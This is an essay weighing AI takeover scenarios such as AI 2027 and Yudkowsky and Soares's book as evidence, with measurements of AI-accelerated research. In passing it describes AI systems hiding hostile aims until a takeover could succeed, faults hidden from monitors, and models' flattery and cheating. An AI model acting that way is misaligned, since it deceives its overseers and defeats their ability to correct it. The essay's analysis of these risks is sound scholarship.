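Yudkowsky's *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) criticizes people for starting discussions of AI with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. A writer chose the events in these films, so they are not a sample of what happens in the real world. A forecaster can say that she does not know, or spread her probability over several outcomes, but a storyteller has to pick one, and the audience then finds it hard to imagine others.

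Critics have made much the same complaint about recent scenarios. According to tportal's *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'*, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, compared *AI 2027* to a Netflix thriller. Fazl Barez of Oxford disagreed with its dates but thought it raised crucial questions.

Philosophers such as Carlsmith have written about these scenarios, but nobody seems to have applied Brown's or Norton's account of thought experiments to them. Norton's account suggests a simple answer to Yudkowsky's complaint. Norton thinks an argument could replace any successful thought experiment, so we can remove the story and see what support is left. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about training and power is just as strong or weak without the story about Sable. If we remove the story about OpenBrain, Kokotajlo and colleagues still have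 their trends and estimates, but nothing that supports the vote.

Writing the story may still have taught Kokotajlo and colleagues something. They say that their research and role-playing exercises forced them to be much more specific than people usually are and gave them a better sense of the strategic situation. This is believable, since a writer who has to say who monitors Agent-4 will notice that she needs a premise about monitoring, though she still has to find support for that premise.

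Brown's account offers scenario writers less, since a committee's vote in October 2027 is not a law of nature.

### Can anything count against them?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that nobody can test Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. The three founded Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They ask for a theory that makes predictions about the AI we already have, not for an example of a hostile superintelligence. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares explain every observation after the fact, taking a model's bad behavior to show its alien drives and its good behavior to show only that its developers trained it to seem nice.

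They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, which is possible but implausible without specific evidence. They also think the known cases of bad behaviour count against the theory, because flattery, cheating and antisemitism are things people do and so suggest human drives rather than alien ones.

One reply is that a weak system has little reason to attempt a takeover. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point response, suggests that AI systems may not try unless they know they could succeed. If so, both sides should expect today's models to be mostly well behaved, and good behaviour does little to decide between the two sides. But then Yudkowsky and Soares cannot claim it as support either.

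Another reply is that the claim that superintelligence will be safe is no easier to test than the claim that it will kill us, because both are predictions about a system that does not exist yet. A claim can also be true even if it is hard to check in advance, such as a prediction that a dam will fail in a flood larger than any it has faced. Engineers test the premises of such a prediction, such as the strength of the concrete, and that seems to me the right standard for AI scenarios too. Barnett and colleagues are right that Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident in their second line than tests of it can yet justify.

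The charge is weaker against *AI 2027*, which gives dates and numbers that events can show to be wrong. The AI Futures Project published grades for its 2025 predictions in February 2026, and it has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. tportal reports that in December 2025 it put superintelligence at around 2034. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

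The sharpest disagreement is over the fourth line of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. They say there is a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill us, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Barnett and colleagues answer that there is a wide range in between. Microsoft, for example, is hard to shut down but could not take over the world. As AI systems pass through this range, developers will see problems and fix them, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Defenders of the book reply that fixing weak systems does not show that the fixes will hold for one powerful enough to kill us.

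How much anyone can learn in the range between depends on how long it lasts. If crossing it would take two years of research at the ordinary pace, developers would have one year if AI doubled that pace. At 50 times the pace, which OpenBrain's algorithmic research reaches in September 2027, they would have about two weeks. Part of this dispute therefore depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, which people can measure.

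### From supposition to measurement

When *AI 2027* came out, readers largely had to suppose that AI would be speeding up AI research by late 2026. On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of the company's models had been rising since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the faster rise in scores.

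The rise in scores has been measured, but its cause is still debated. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, and METR admits that readers have to rely on its judgment more than they should. The size of the speed-up also depends on what is measured. Employees using the strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, far more than the doubling in overall progress.

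The scenario also requires AI to replace researchers rather than just help them. According to The Indian Express, METR found that people were still directing the research at Anthropic, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the AI Futures Project's forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, five days after METR's report. They calculate that AI has made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, which puts the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. A rival model that gave it a 40% chance would have gained at least tenfold in credibility relative to theirs.

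All of them now think that a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027. They mean roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They get mid-2028 by extrapolating from employees' reports of how much AI helps them, and a median of February 2027 by adjusting their main model to match the 1.7 figure. So the second and third steps of *AI 2027* still depend on extrapolation, though from better data. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts that the report supports earlier dates but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

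The new forecast also has an antecedent, that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The forecasters want people to make it false, as do Yudkowsky and Soares. If the system had a 0.6 probability of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and the chance of no slowdown were 0.7 (both figures are illustrative), we could conclude only that its overall probability of arriving in 2027 is at least 0.42.

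METR did not measure what Agent-4 would want or how a committee would vote. In a story with five steps, each with a probability of 0.8, learning that one step has happened raises the probability of the whole story from 0.33 to 0.41 if the other steps stay as likely as before, but their probabilities may change. Faster research leaves developers less time to find hidden faults, which makes the later steps of the race ending more likely. But evidence of faster research could also persuade a real committee to vote for the slowdown.
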